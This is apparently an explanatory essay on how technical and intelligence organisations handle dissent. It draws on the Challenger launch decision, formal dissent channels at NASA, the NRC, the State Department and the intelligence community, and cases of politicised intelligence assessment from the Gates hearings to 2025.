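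The engineers' untidy charts had also persuaded Lund and Kilminster, at least until the private discussion. So one slide might not have saved the crew, although it could have made the managers' reversal harder to justify. A better time to draw it was 1985, when there was no countdown, but the Rogers Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had ever done the analysis.

### How damage became acceptable

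The engineers also had to argue against their company's earlier decisions to accept O-ring damage. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After it burned one in November 1981, NASA and Thiokol kept flying and began working out how much burning they could accept. By March 1984 they had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, and they accepted this because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test.

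In February 1985, after the coldest flight, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It called this "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time Marshall's 18-page analysis reached NASA headquarters, it was one page long and did not mention temperature. When the first ring failed to seal at all that April, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem before anyone had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it".

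Each time a shuttle survived some damage, engineers and managers came to treat that damage as normal, and slightly worse damage then looked like a small step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of the teleconference and its background (discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The reasoning had some basis, since a safe flight is some evidence of safety. But a safe flight at 70°F is little evidence that one at 26°F will be safe, and a burned seal that held is also evidence that the design is wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Rogers Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette.

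A dissenter whose team used to accept the risk has to say so openly and explain why the team was mistaken. Boisjoly did this in a July 1985 memo to Lund, in which he called flying without fear of failure a "mistakenly accepted position" and warned of "loss of human life". But on the night of the call, he began with a chart that also included reasons the shuttle could fly.

### Who had to prove what

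Lund told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, could not find any, and recommended launching. He realised only days later that the two sides had switched roles.

Nobody could have met the new standard. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six joints held the next day, so any proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

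The same thing happened over ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, the orbiter's main contractor, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. The managers told the morning meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". That statement is a refusal if the contractor has to show that a launch is safe, but Aldrich took it as only a reservation, which is what it is if the contractor has to show that the launch is dangerous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Rogers Commission criticised both Rockwell's ambiguity and NASA's apparent demand for proof of danger.

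A presenter who notices this shift can describe it aloud. Lund might have said, "At every review until now, you have asked us to show that the joint will seal, but tonight you are asking us to show that it will fail. We can't show either at this temperature. Which standard do you want us to meet?" This accuses no one, and it obliges the leader to choose a standard openly, where others can object.

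NASA could reasonably reply that nobody can prove a shuttle safe, so a rule that demanded proof would have grounded every flight. It is therefore better to ask what probability of failure the leader would accept, and to agree beforehand what happens if nobody can estimate it, as some AI developers have tried to do with precautionary rules. McDonald proposed a more practical default of 40°F, which he understood to be the bottom of the motor's approved range. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F minimum, but not how it could accept anything below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours however cold the air was.

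### What a technical team should show

A team should show every case, including the uneventful ones, then the range it has tested, then how far the decision lies outside that range. With the flight record that the Rogers Commission assembled afterwards, Thiokol's case would have fitted on one page:

> We recommend that you do not launch tomorrow morning. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The coldest flight was at 53°F. The air will be about 26°F at launch, so these O-rings will probably be more than 20 degrees colder than any we have flown. Every damaged flight came home, and the seals may well work below 53°F, but we cannot say how likely a failure is at this temperature. We think a cold ring may seal too late for the second ring to help. We accepted this risk last February, before we had tested how slowly cold rings recover.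 A test of a complete joint at 25°F could change our minds.

The page separates what the flights showed from what the engineers feared, so a listener who doubts the proposed failure mechanism still has to account for the flight record. It also presents 53°F as the lowest temperature the evidence covers, which is easier to defend than calling it the temperature at which the seals stop working.

Thiokol's engineers had about six hours to prepare. A team with so little time may not be able to collect the cases in which nothing went wrong. If so, it should say how many are missing, so that nobody mistakes a list of failures for the whole record.

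The invented AI test team's better memo reported all 20 runs but did not say how the team's replica differed from a real company's network. The team should add this before the leader asks, and explain which differences could make the model more dangerous than the tests suggest and which could make it less dangerous.

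## Formal channels for dissent in governments and technical agencies

The engineers who still objected at the end of the Challenger teleconference could have used a dissent channel, a formal route by which a disagreement reaches a leader and must be recorded or answered. American agencies run several, and they differ a good deal in what they promise:

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Who answers, and when | What the leader sees |
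|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) | An intelligence agency | A judgement in the estimate | Nobody has to | The agency's view, in the estimate |
| Analytic ombudsman | Analysts in the Director of National Intelligence's office | Bias or bad method | The ombudsman, with no deadline | Nothing automatically |
| State Department Dissent Channel | US citizens on the staff | Foreign policy | Policy Planning Staff, in 30–60 days | The message itself |
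| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) non-concurrence | Employees | A draft | Managers, in 11–15 business days | The objection, with the draft |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A settled position | A senior manager, in 11–21 business days | A review of the objection |
| NASA formal dissent | People working on a project | A technical or management decision | The next manager up, with no fixed deadline | Both sides' case |

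### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

An agency that disagrees with part of a National Intelligence Estimate can put its own view in the text, but an individual analyst who disagrees has to persuade the head of the agency first.

In September 2002 senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on going to war, and the intelligence agencies wrote one in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. It thought Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear weapon and was making at least a limited effort to get one, but it found that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme, and it declined to project when Iraq would have a weapon.

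Much of the argument was about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's bureau accepted that judgement and thought they were most likely for artillery rockets. But the Energy Department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so the majority could count its support for that conclusion even though it had rejected one of their main pieces of evidence.

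The estimate presented both dissents near the front, but the shorter versions included less about them. The CIA's public paper, released on 4 October, omitted the State Department bureau's view of the nuclear programme. On the tubes, it said only that "some" specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell whether "some" meant two junior analysts or the people who knew most about centrifuges. President Bush's one-page summary was better, because it named both departments as believing a conventional use more likely, according to a 2006 report by the journalist Murray Waas.

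The bureau's doubts about a third piece of evidence, reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, were harder to find. It called the reports "highly dubious" in an annex, many pages from the passage that repeated them. Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. In July, White House officials said that neither he nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate. After the invasion, American inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were best explained as rocket parts.

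Fuller summaries might not have changed the decision to invade. The State Department's bureau agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and did not dispute the judgement, also wrong, that he already had chemical and biological ones. Still, an agency that expects others to shorten its dissent can write the sentence it wants them to keep. For example, "The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists think these tubes are probably not for centrifuges" is only 13 words long, so anyone who cuts it has to do so deliberately.

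### The 2004 act and the ombudsman

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence and requires National Intelligence Estimates to present and explain alternative conclusions. It also requires the director to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, in which a separate group tries to reach a different conclusion from the same information, though agencies have to do this only "as appropriate". The director must also make someone responsible for analytic integrity, which involves reviewing finished reports, now against the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and reporting to Congress every year.

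Finally, the act requires the director to name a person, known as the analytic ombudsman, whom analysts in the director's office can approach about biased, badly argued or politicised work. The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate and start an inquiry.

An ombudsman can best help an analyst who objects to how colleagues reached a judgement. In the dispute over the tubes, an ombudsman might have asked whether the drafters had given the centrifuge specialists a proper hearing, but would have been no more qualified than anyone else to say what the tubes were for. The act also does not let a lone analyst put a dissent into an estimate.

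### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a written right to dissent since February 1971. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, quotes the bulletin that promised they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The new rules did not specify who should receive these statements. The chair of the Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected that nothing obliged the department to act on them (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). On 8 April 1972 the department created the Dissent Channel and made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's strategy office, responsible for answering dissents.

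Any US citizen on the State Department's staff can send a message through its Dissent Channel without going through an editor or agency head. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), recipients include the secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for political affairs. Senders can ask the department's planning staff to narrow or widen the list, and the planning staff must acknowledge each message within two working days. Employees cannot use the channel for personnel or administrative complaints unless these bear significantly on foreign policy. The rules forbid reprisals, and the inspector general looks into signs of impropriety.

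Employees still worry that dissent will hurt their careers. The Foreign Service Journal (2015) printed an account by a new officer in Mexico who was considering writing a dissent about immigration law. The officer asked past winners of the American Foreign Service Association's dissent awards for advice. One said he probably wouldn't do it in the officer's place, and recalled spending many nights at his screen imagining how his own dissent might ruin his career before he sent it.

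According to The Foreign Service Journal's 2023 history, recent dissents have led to new policies and changed existing ones. The messages are still classified, so outsiders cannot check this. The same issue's claim that most dissent in the State Department happens in ordinary memos and meetings is more believable.

The time allowed for a reply can be too long when a warning is urgent. On 13 July 2021, about two dozen officials at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to ask for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read and answered the message, and that it had not predicted a collapse before the troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August, 33 days after the officials wrote, but the department's rules would have allowed a reply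 on the 40th day.

The channel's present standing is a little unclear. The State Department (2025) marked the entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as "currently under review" in the 8 April 2025 edition of its organisation manual. Many other offices had the same label, so this is weak evidence of any change to the channel. The Congressional Research Service listed employees of USAID, the foreign aid agency, among the channel's users, but the government folded what was left of USAID into the department in July 2025.

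### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Employees who disagree with a draft can file a non-concurrence, and once the agency has settled its position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Both procedures are meant for disagreements that remain after a discussion with the supervisor.

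Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2023 rules, a differing professional opinion (DPO) went to the head of an office or region (NRC, 2023). A panel of employees who knew the subject, chosen with the dissenter's input, reviewed it. That head then decided, and the dissenter could appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the most senior member of staff. Employees could write their filings during working hours, or ask a manager to file for them to stay anonymous. Managers could not hold a filing against anyone in a performance review. Dissenters kept their right to go to the inspector general or Congress, but they had to carry out the final decision even if they disagreed with it.

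### An inspector's dissent over Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck had been the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. Peck wrote in his *Differing Professional Opinion* (DPO) on the plant that, according to this study, three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake assumed in its safe-shutdown design. He thought the NRC had let the plant run outside its licence. The local newspaper New Times reported that he filed the DPO after an unsuccessful non-concurrence and recommended shutting both reactors until the company had amended the licence.

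The agency's own records, released as the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, give the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2013 | Peck files the DPO |
| 31 July | The programme's manager accepts it |
| 2 August | She forwards it to Eric Leeds, head of the reactor office |
| 3 September | Leeds's office sets up a panel of three |
| 29 November | The 120-day target passes |
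| 29 May 2014 | Leeds decides against Peck, after 302 days |
| 23 June | Peck appeals |
| 9 September | Mark Satorius, the Executive Director, rejects the appeal |

Leeds received the DPO because Peck was disputing a position Leeds's own office had taken, so Leeds was judging his own office's work, though with a panel's advice. In late August, Peck wrote that he was beginning to think the DPO "had been lost in the system". He also objected to a proposed panel member from the same division as the main author of the NRC's position. That person did not join the panel, but someone else from the division did. Peck said he could accept this if everybody recognised that the position's main author should have no input.

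The Executive Director's office approved four extensions. The reasons included staff leave, a government shutdown, an illness, an added peer review and repeated waits for information from the company. Some of the delay was avoidable, but the panel would have reached a worse answer if it had ignored the company's information.

The panel concluded that the licence needed no amendment because shaking from the most recently discovered fault, the Shoreline, would not exceed levels that the plant's design and licensing had already covered. Satorius agreed, and thought Peck had defined the licence too narrowly by leaving out an earlier evaluation of the larger Hosgri fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, maintains in *Diablo Canyon* that there is "little doubt" Peck was right.

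The public argument was mostly about whether the plant could withstand an earthquake, but Peck had told the programme's manager that his DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues". He assumed that the earthquake calculations were correct and asked whether the NRC was enforcing the licence, which made his filing closer to a noncompliance report than to a threat assessment. According to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*, he identified no immediate or significant safety issue. But newspapers led with his written statement that nobody knew whether the plant's equipment could withstand strong shaking from the faults, which Blood (2014) reported for the Associated Press in *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown*.

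Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) accused the NRC of suppressing the report for more than a year. The records show that the NRC was slow and secretive, and that managers were told to discourage "hallway talk", but they show no attempt to suppress the case. After the final decision, the NRC let Peck choose whether to publish the file, publish it without his name or keep it closed. He chose to publish it, and the NRC put all eight documents online the next day. The Associated Press had already disclosed his report, so officials were in a hurry to publish their reasons.

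### Faster answers and no appeals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since rewritten its procedure for differing professional opinions. In a 2025 report, it told Congress that staff had filed 63 of these opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the effort and abolished them.

The figures support this less well than they seem to. If one appeal in 25 corrects a mistake, appeals are worthwhile whenever correcting a mistake is worth more than the effort of 25 appeals. That could easily be true for reactor safety but not for a dispute about paperwork. The low success rate may mean that nearly all the first decisions were sound, or that executive directors seldom overrule their office heads. The NRC did not say how many of the 63 dissenters got something from the first decision, which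 would be a better measure of the programme.

Staff now rate each issue as low, medium or high in significance. They record and close low issues without further action, check medium ones for compliance problems or gaps in the rules, and move high ones to a process for urgent decisions. But the dissenter and the agency may disagree about how significant the danger is. If the person doing the rating shares the agency's view, a dissenter who thinks a danger the agency considers small is large may get a low rating and have nowhere to appeal.

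The new targets are much shorter. The old process allowed 135 business days for a DPO, and non-concurrences took 59 on average. The 2025 report gave targets of 30 days for a DPO and 20 for a non-concurrence, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) lists 11–21 and 11–15 business days. Mike King, the Executive Director, told the magazine that staff used the two procedures at most ten times a year and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". People assigned to a case will now work on nothing else, which should remove much of the delay Peck faced. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they do not show that a panel can review a question like Peck's in a month.

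The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, also wants the NRC to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. But someone has to decide what is proportionate before knowing whether the dissenter is right.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA adopted its formal dissent procedure after losing a second shuttle. Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers studying the damage, wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because, he later told investigators, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been required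 to prove the shuttle unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been before the Challenger launch 17 years earlier.

Under the rules that followed, somebody who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The next manager up decides, and the dissent can go as high as NASA's administrator. If there is no time to write, the two sides can argue their cases aloud with everyone affected present and write the document afterwards. On the night before Challenger's launch, this process would have taken Thiokol's objection to Aldrich, who never heard about it.

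The joint document is the best feature of any of these channels, because the two sides must find out what they disagree about before a leader chooses. It also makes either side less able to describe the other's view unfairly.

NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer used the milder option in June 2006. They recorded their opposition to launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off its fuel tank, but did not appeal when Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to fly. They feared losing the shuttle, but the crew could have sheltered in the space station if foam had damaged Discovery. The shuttle flew safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right, but he made the decision knowing who disagreed, why, and which loss they feared.

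### Whether channels do more good than harm

Critics say a channel lets an organisation absorb a dissent and carry on as before. A leader with an official place to put objections may feel that filing them is enough. Peck's case fits this description, since he got a panel, a decision, an appeal and a published file, but the NRC's position was unchanged after nearly 14 months. The Dissent Channel's history fits it too, because the department's early procedures were meant to keep dissent in-house, at least at first.

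But a channel that never changed a decision could still be worth having if the decisions were right, so it is hard to evaluate a channel by its outcomes without an independent judgement of who was right. The formal figures also leave out dissents that succeeded before anyone filed them. A manager who knows that an employee can file a DPO has a reason to settle the matter informally, and nobody counts those cases. No agency seems to have compared its decisions with and without a channel, so the size of this effect is unknown.

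Another criticism of formal dissent channels is that they reward institutional rivalry. Dissents in National Intelligence Estimates are the most open to this criticism because only agencies can make them, and agencies have budgets to defend. In September 1961, the other agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more American missiles, dissented with a figure of about 50. The true number was about four. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had this sort of advocacy in mind when it doubted the value of more dissenting opinions.

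However, the agency with the most at stake often has the most expertise. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical and biological agents. The Air Force operated drones and had specialists in them. Leaders therefore need to know both what expertise a dissenting agency has and what it stands to gain. A dissent deserves extra attention if it goes against the agency's own interest, for example if a military service plays down an enemy weapon that would justify a bigger budget.

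Lateness is the most serious problem when the dissent is a warning. A DPO can begin only after the NRC has taken a position, when people already have a decision to defend. The Kabul message was sent about a month before the city fell. Shorter deadlines help, but the NRC's process became faster partly by giving up appeals. NASA's oral procedure seems a better model for emergencies because it reduces paperwork and keeps the right to appeal to higher officials.

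On balance, the channels look worth keeping. They are used too seldom to be much of a burden, and without them Peck's objection or the embassy's warning might have stopped at the first unsympathetic manager. They are a poor substitute for a leader who asks who disagrees. In the cases here, they mostly got objections read and recorded, and much less often changed a decision.

### Choosing a channel

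A dissenter should first compare the channel's deadline for replying with the date of the harm. If the decision is on Friday and the reply is due in a month, the dissenter should speak to the leader or the leader's staff directly and file afterwards for the record. If the position is still a draft, objecting now is better than waiting for the final version. At the NRC, that means filing a non-concurrence, and in an NIE, it means convincing their own agency's representative before the agencies meet to approve the text.

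The channel should also suit the complaint. An ombudsman or inspector general can investigate a report of noncompliance, but someone who thinks the leader underestimates a danger needs a reader who can weigh the evidence and change the decision. Peck's DPO combined a claim about the licence with doubts about earthquakes, which let each side say the other had missed the point. Two separate filings would have been clearer.

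Dissenters benefit from finding out who will write the response to their dissent. If it is the person whose judgement is in dispute, they can ask for a reviewer from another office, as Peck did, and should do so before the panel meets. Where a channel lets dissenters choose the recipients, as the State Department's does, a short list that includes the person who controls the decision is better than a long one, which looks like a campaign and is more likely to leak.

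Whatever the channel, someone will probably summarise the dissent before the leader sees it, so the opening of the filing should also state the expertise behind the objection and the last date on which an answer would be useful.

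## When leaders put pressure on the assessment itself

Dissent channels help analysts when a leader has read their assessment and disagrees with it, but they help less when the leader wants a different assessment. Politicisation means changing an assessment to suit a policy or a leader's preference rather than the evidence. Analysts can also politicise their own assessments by guessing what the leader wants and writing that.

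The fullest public argument about politicisation followed President George H. W. Bush's 1991 nomination of Robert Gates as Director of Central Intelligence. Gates had run the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 under William Casey, and several former colleagues accused him of slanting it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991), the witnesses broadly agreed on what politicisation means, but not on who does it or how to recognise it. Melvin Goodman, a former manager of Soviet analysis, blamed leaders who impose judgements without evidence and suppress unwelcome ones. Kay Oliver, who still worked in the CIA's Soviet office, pointed out that analysts also slant their work when they want to offset a policy they think is mistaken.

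### Pressure and ordinary editing

A leader is entitled to ask hard questions, reject a muddled draft and demand better evidence. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the Soviet office under Gates, said that managers must be sure they can stand behind a judgement, and that analysts who contradict the boss should expect to need a very well-prepared case. A leader who still disagrees can say so separately. Casey's first deputy, Admiral Inman, recalled that when Casey disliked an estimate, he put his own view in a covering note. Casey's 1984 memo to Reagan on the war scare likewise left the agreed estimate unchanged.

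A leader's demands on a draft become pressure when no evidence would satisfy him, or when only unwelcome drafts have to meet them. Each correction may be right, but if he checks only the drafts he dislikes, he leaves errors that favour his view uncorrected in the others.

An analyst can look for four signs, each of which has an innocent version:

| Sign of pressure | Innocent version | What helps to tell them apart |
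|---|---|---|
| The leader sets the conclusion first | Asking for the best case for one explanation | Whether the paper tells readers that it is one-sided |
| New authors redraft until a version suits | Replacing a weak draft | Whether the leader can name a flaw other than the conclusion |
| Dissent disappears from the summary | Shortening the text | Whether the cuts fall on both sides |
| Managers leave out expert reviewers | Protecting a secret source | Whether they also leave out experts cleared to see it |

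Reassigning a paper, which Goodman called "judge-shopping", can mislead readers even if every author is honest, because readers see only the last paper. Suppose Moscow had nothing to do with an attack, and each analyst who studies the evidence has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it did. A leader who asks one analyst will probably get the right answer. If he keeps reassigning the paper until somebody blames Moscow, he has a 67% chance of getting that answer from one of the first five analysts (1 − 0.8⁵), as long as they make their mistakes independently.

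### Soviet support for terrorism, 1981

In early 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of backing international terrorism. Goodman later told senators that Haig had no evidence. The intelligence agencies began a Special National Intelligence Estimate on the question. By late April, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had submitted a version that Casey criticised, and the National Intelligence Council had redrafted the estimate. In a memo to Casey, *SNIE on Soviet Support for Terrorism* (1981), the DIA accepted his criticism of its own version but declined to endorse the new one because it had not fixed the problems he had identified.

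The agencies finished the estimate on 27 May. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, senior analyst Harold Ford testified that the estimate found no proof that Moscow was masterminding terrorism around the world, much to Casey's chagrin. But Reuters' *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets* (2001) describes a 1981 report that claimed there was "conclusive evidence" that the Soviet Union supported revolutionary groups that used terrorism. That report was probably the same estimate.

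Both findings can be true, because arming guerrillas who also plant bombs is different from planning the bombings. A leader can therefore get a welcome headline without changing any facts, by asking whether Moscow helps anybody who uses terrorism instead of whether it directs terrorists. The wider question was fair, provided that readers could see which question the agencies had answered.

If Ford was right, the repeated redrafting did not give Casey the conclusion he wanted. Oliver said in 1991 that information that had emerged since 1985 revealed more about past Soviet use of political violence. This supports Casey's general suspicion, but not the claim that Moscow ran terrorism worldwide.

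### Mexico, 1984

In 1984 John Horton, the National Intelligence Officer for Latin America, was responsible for an estimate of Mexico's economic and political troubles. He thought the danger was smaller than CIA Director William Casey believed. According to press reports at the time, Casey rewrote the estimate over Horton's objections to suggest that the troubles could endanger Mexico's stability and American security. Horton resigned in May, shortly before Mexico's president visited Washington. A gloomy estimate would have been useful to officials who wanted to put pressure on the Mexican president.

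Horton (1985), in *Why I Quit the CIA*, wrote that Casey, the agency's director, had pressed him for an estimate "that would satisfy him". Casey helped to make policy on Central America, so the pressure came from the person who might otherwise have protected the estimators from policymakers. Horton also argued there that an estimate should show the agencies' doubts and disagreements rather than be blandly unanimous.

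Casey (1985), in *Mr. Casey Replies*, answered that Horton's meaning was not entirely clear. He said that concern about events had prompted the estimate and that the agencies had followed their normal procedure, in which each agency head presents his own organisation's judgements. This defence is reasonable, since the other agencies had a chance to object. But it does not fully answer Horton, because a leader can choose the conclusion first and still follow every step of the procedure.

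Horton had disappointed Casey before, when he worked on a count of the Cubans in Grenada. Washington claimed that there were more than 1,000, but Cuba's figure of 786 was correct. Casey found Horton's report "unimaginative", an objection that an analyst cannot answer with evidence.

Mexico's government did not collapse, and its ruling party kept the presidency until 2000. This outcome supports Horton's view, but only slightly if Casey's version described instability as a possibility. Horton wrote in a second letter, in *Intelligence Judgments*, that who was right about Mexico mattered less than how to keep the passions of the moment from diluting the intelligence that presidents receive.

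### The attempt on the Pope

In May 1981 a Turkish gunman, Mehmet Ali Agca, shot and wounded Pope John Paul II. CIA analysts at first saw little reason for Moscow to want the Pope dead, because they believed he was helping to keep Poland calm. In 1983 they concluded that the Soviets were not behind the attack. By the time of the CIA's *Assessment of Responsibility for Papal Assassination Attempt* (1984), they thought Agca probably had not acted alone. New reports, which Goodman described as second- and third-hand, then implicated the Soviet military.

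At a meeting in 1985, Casey said he believed the Soviets were responsible, and his deputy, John McMahon, disagreed. MacEachin recalled that Gates suggested gathering everything the agency had, including circumstantial evidence, to see how strong the case for Soviet involvement looked. MacEachin and Oliver wrote a preface explaining that this was the paper's purpose. Lance Haus, the manager who supervised the paper, dropped the preface after talking to Oliver.

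Gates signed a covering memo to the president and other senior readers. It called the paper the CIA's first comprehensive examination of who was behind the shooting, although the 1983 paper had reviewed the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. The memo presented the findings "with some confidence" but added that questions remained and probably always would.

Goodman accused Gates of ordering a one-sided paper, rewriting its main judgements and removing the preface. People who had worked on the paper, as Goodman had not, contradicted him under oath. Haus said that he had removed the preface and drafted the memo himself. Haus and the principal author, Elizabeth Seeger, remembered Gates calling himself "agnostic" about Soviet involvement. Seeger also recalled that somebody on the executive floor had wanted a title that tied the shooting more closely to the Kremlin, and that Gates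 had refused.

The internal review criticized the paper more than its own authors did. Gates had been uneasy enough to ask Ross Cowey to lead a team reviewing all the CIA's work on the shooting. Cowey's team praised how the 1985 paper assembled the facts, but found that it had neglected other explanations and given too few warnings about its sources, and that the authors had not consulted colleagues properly. Apart from the two main authors, the team found nobody at the working level who agreed with the paper's overall argument. It did not find that Gates or Casey had dictated the conclusion, but it thought that analysts' belief that senior officials were biased might have skewed the result anyway.

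Gates did not pass these criticisms on to the paper's recipients. He told senators that the paper and the memo had already mentioned gaps in the evidence, but conceded that the memo should have warned readers about the alternatives.

The case for Soviet involvement is still unproven. The CIA (1987) noted that court testimony had supported some of Agca's story, including Italian customs officials' admission that they had taken money not to seal a Bulgarian truck. His central claim, that he had plotted with Bulgarian officials, remained unproven. In The Daily Signal's *CIA Confirmed Russians' Role in Shooting of Pope John Paul II*, the Reagan biographer Paul Kengor claims that a secret CIA inquiry did blame Moscow, and that Casey briefed Reagan on it on 16 May 1985. Nobody has released such a report. The briefing date is also close to that of the disputed paper, so the inquiry and the paper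 may have used the same evidence. Even if Kengor is right, the paper's readers needed to know that it argued for one side.

### The Gates hearings

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the accusations by interviewing about 80 analysts and reviewing several hundred documents, and the documents often favoured Gates. Goodman said, for instance, that when an analyst could not link drug dealers to terrorists, Gates gave the project to another analyst. But CIA and interagency assessments from 1983, 1985 and 1987 all found that terrorist groups were not systematically involved in the drug trade.

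Goodman also accused Gates of letting operations officers exaggerate the success of the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels whom Washington supported. The CIA's inspector general had found a cell in the operations branch guilty of "warping and hyping" intelligence about the Contras. But he judged the agency's finished reports balanced and did not connect Gates personally with the slanting. He did fault Gates's former directorate for letting the cell interfere.

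Gates's supporters also had a good general argument. They argued that a CIA that existed to please the administration would not have reported that Soviet military spending was levelling off, or that Soviet missiles were less accurate than previously thought, two examples that The Nation took from their testimony. Richard Kerr, the acting director, added that senior officials disagreed so much that he would not have known whom to slant the analysis for. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Democrats on Panel Turn Against Gates* reports that Republican senators dismissed the accusations as hearsay. Goodman admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of Gates's role in one dispute, over Soviet chemical weapons.

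Ford was a more damaging witness. He had written *Estimative Intelligence*, still advised the CIA, and had planned to support Gates until he read the internal documents. He testified that Gates had "ignored or scorned" assessments that differed from his own, and that this would have been acceptable if Gates had been "uniquely all-seeing".

The critics' best argument was about unwelcome papers that analysts never wrote, because these leave no altered drafts for investigators to find. Jennifer Glaudemans, a former Soviet analyst, compared politicisation to fog, which nobody can nail to a wall but which still affects how people behave. Wayne Limberg, who had managed a branch of the Soviet office, remembered arguing with analysts who did not want to start a paper because "Gates will never let it out". The Los Angeles Times' *Testimony Supports Claim That Gates Politicized Data* (1991) reports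 that Limberg also swore that in 1986 Gates had rejected a report he had requested, after it found that Soviet aid to the Third World was declining.

Gates replied that when he asked analysts whether anyone had distorted their work, they nearly always said no, but that they had heard of it happening in the next branch over. He thought many of them blamed politics when managers had simply rejected weak work. Graham Fuller, a former national intelligence officer, believed the Soviet office was itself biased towards a benign view of Soviet aims in the Third World.

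MacEachin complained that nobody accused of politicisation can ever be acquitted. He had a point, because diffuse pressure could explain any set of documents, including a fair one. A better test would have been to list the papers that analysts had proposed and then dropped, and count how many would have displeased Casey. From the testimony alone, it seems likely that some analysts censored themselves, but unlikely that Gates routinely told them what to conclude.

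Gates conceded that Casey's strong views and involvement in policy had encouraged the belief that policy was driving analysis. He promised to judge managers partly on the integrity of their analysis and to have the inspector general hear complaints about it. The ombudsman now does part of that job. The committee recommended Gates by 11 votes to 4, and 31 senators voted against him in the full Senate. Goodman told Democracy Now! (2006) that this was more votes against than all previous CIA directors had received combined.

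### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was not coordinating the operations of Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The conclusion undercut the Trump administration's legal reasoning, according to The Washington Times (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that a February memo leaked in late March and that a revision in early April softened the language but kept the judgement. The government released the revised version in early May. Within days Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, fired the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and its vice chair, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office called them Biden holdovers who had politicised intelligence.

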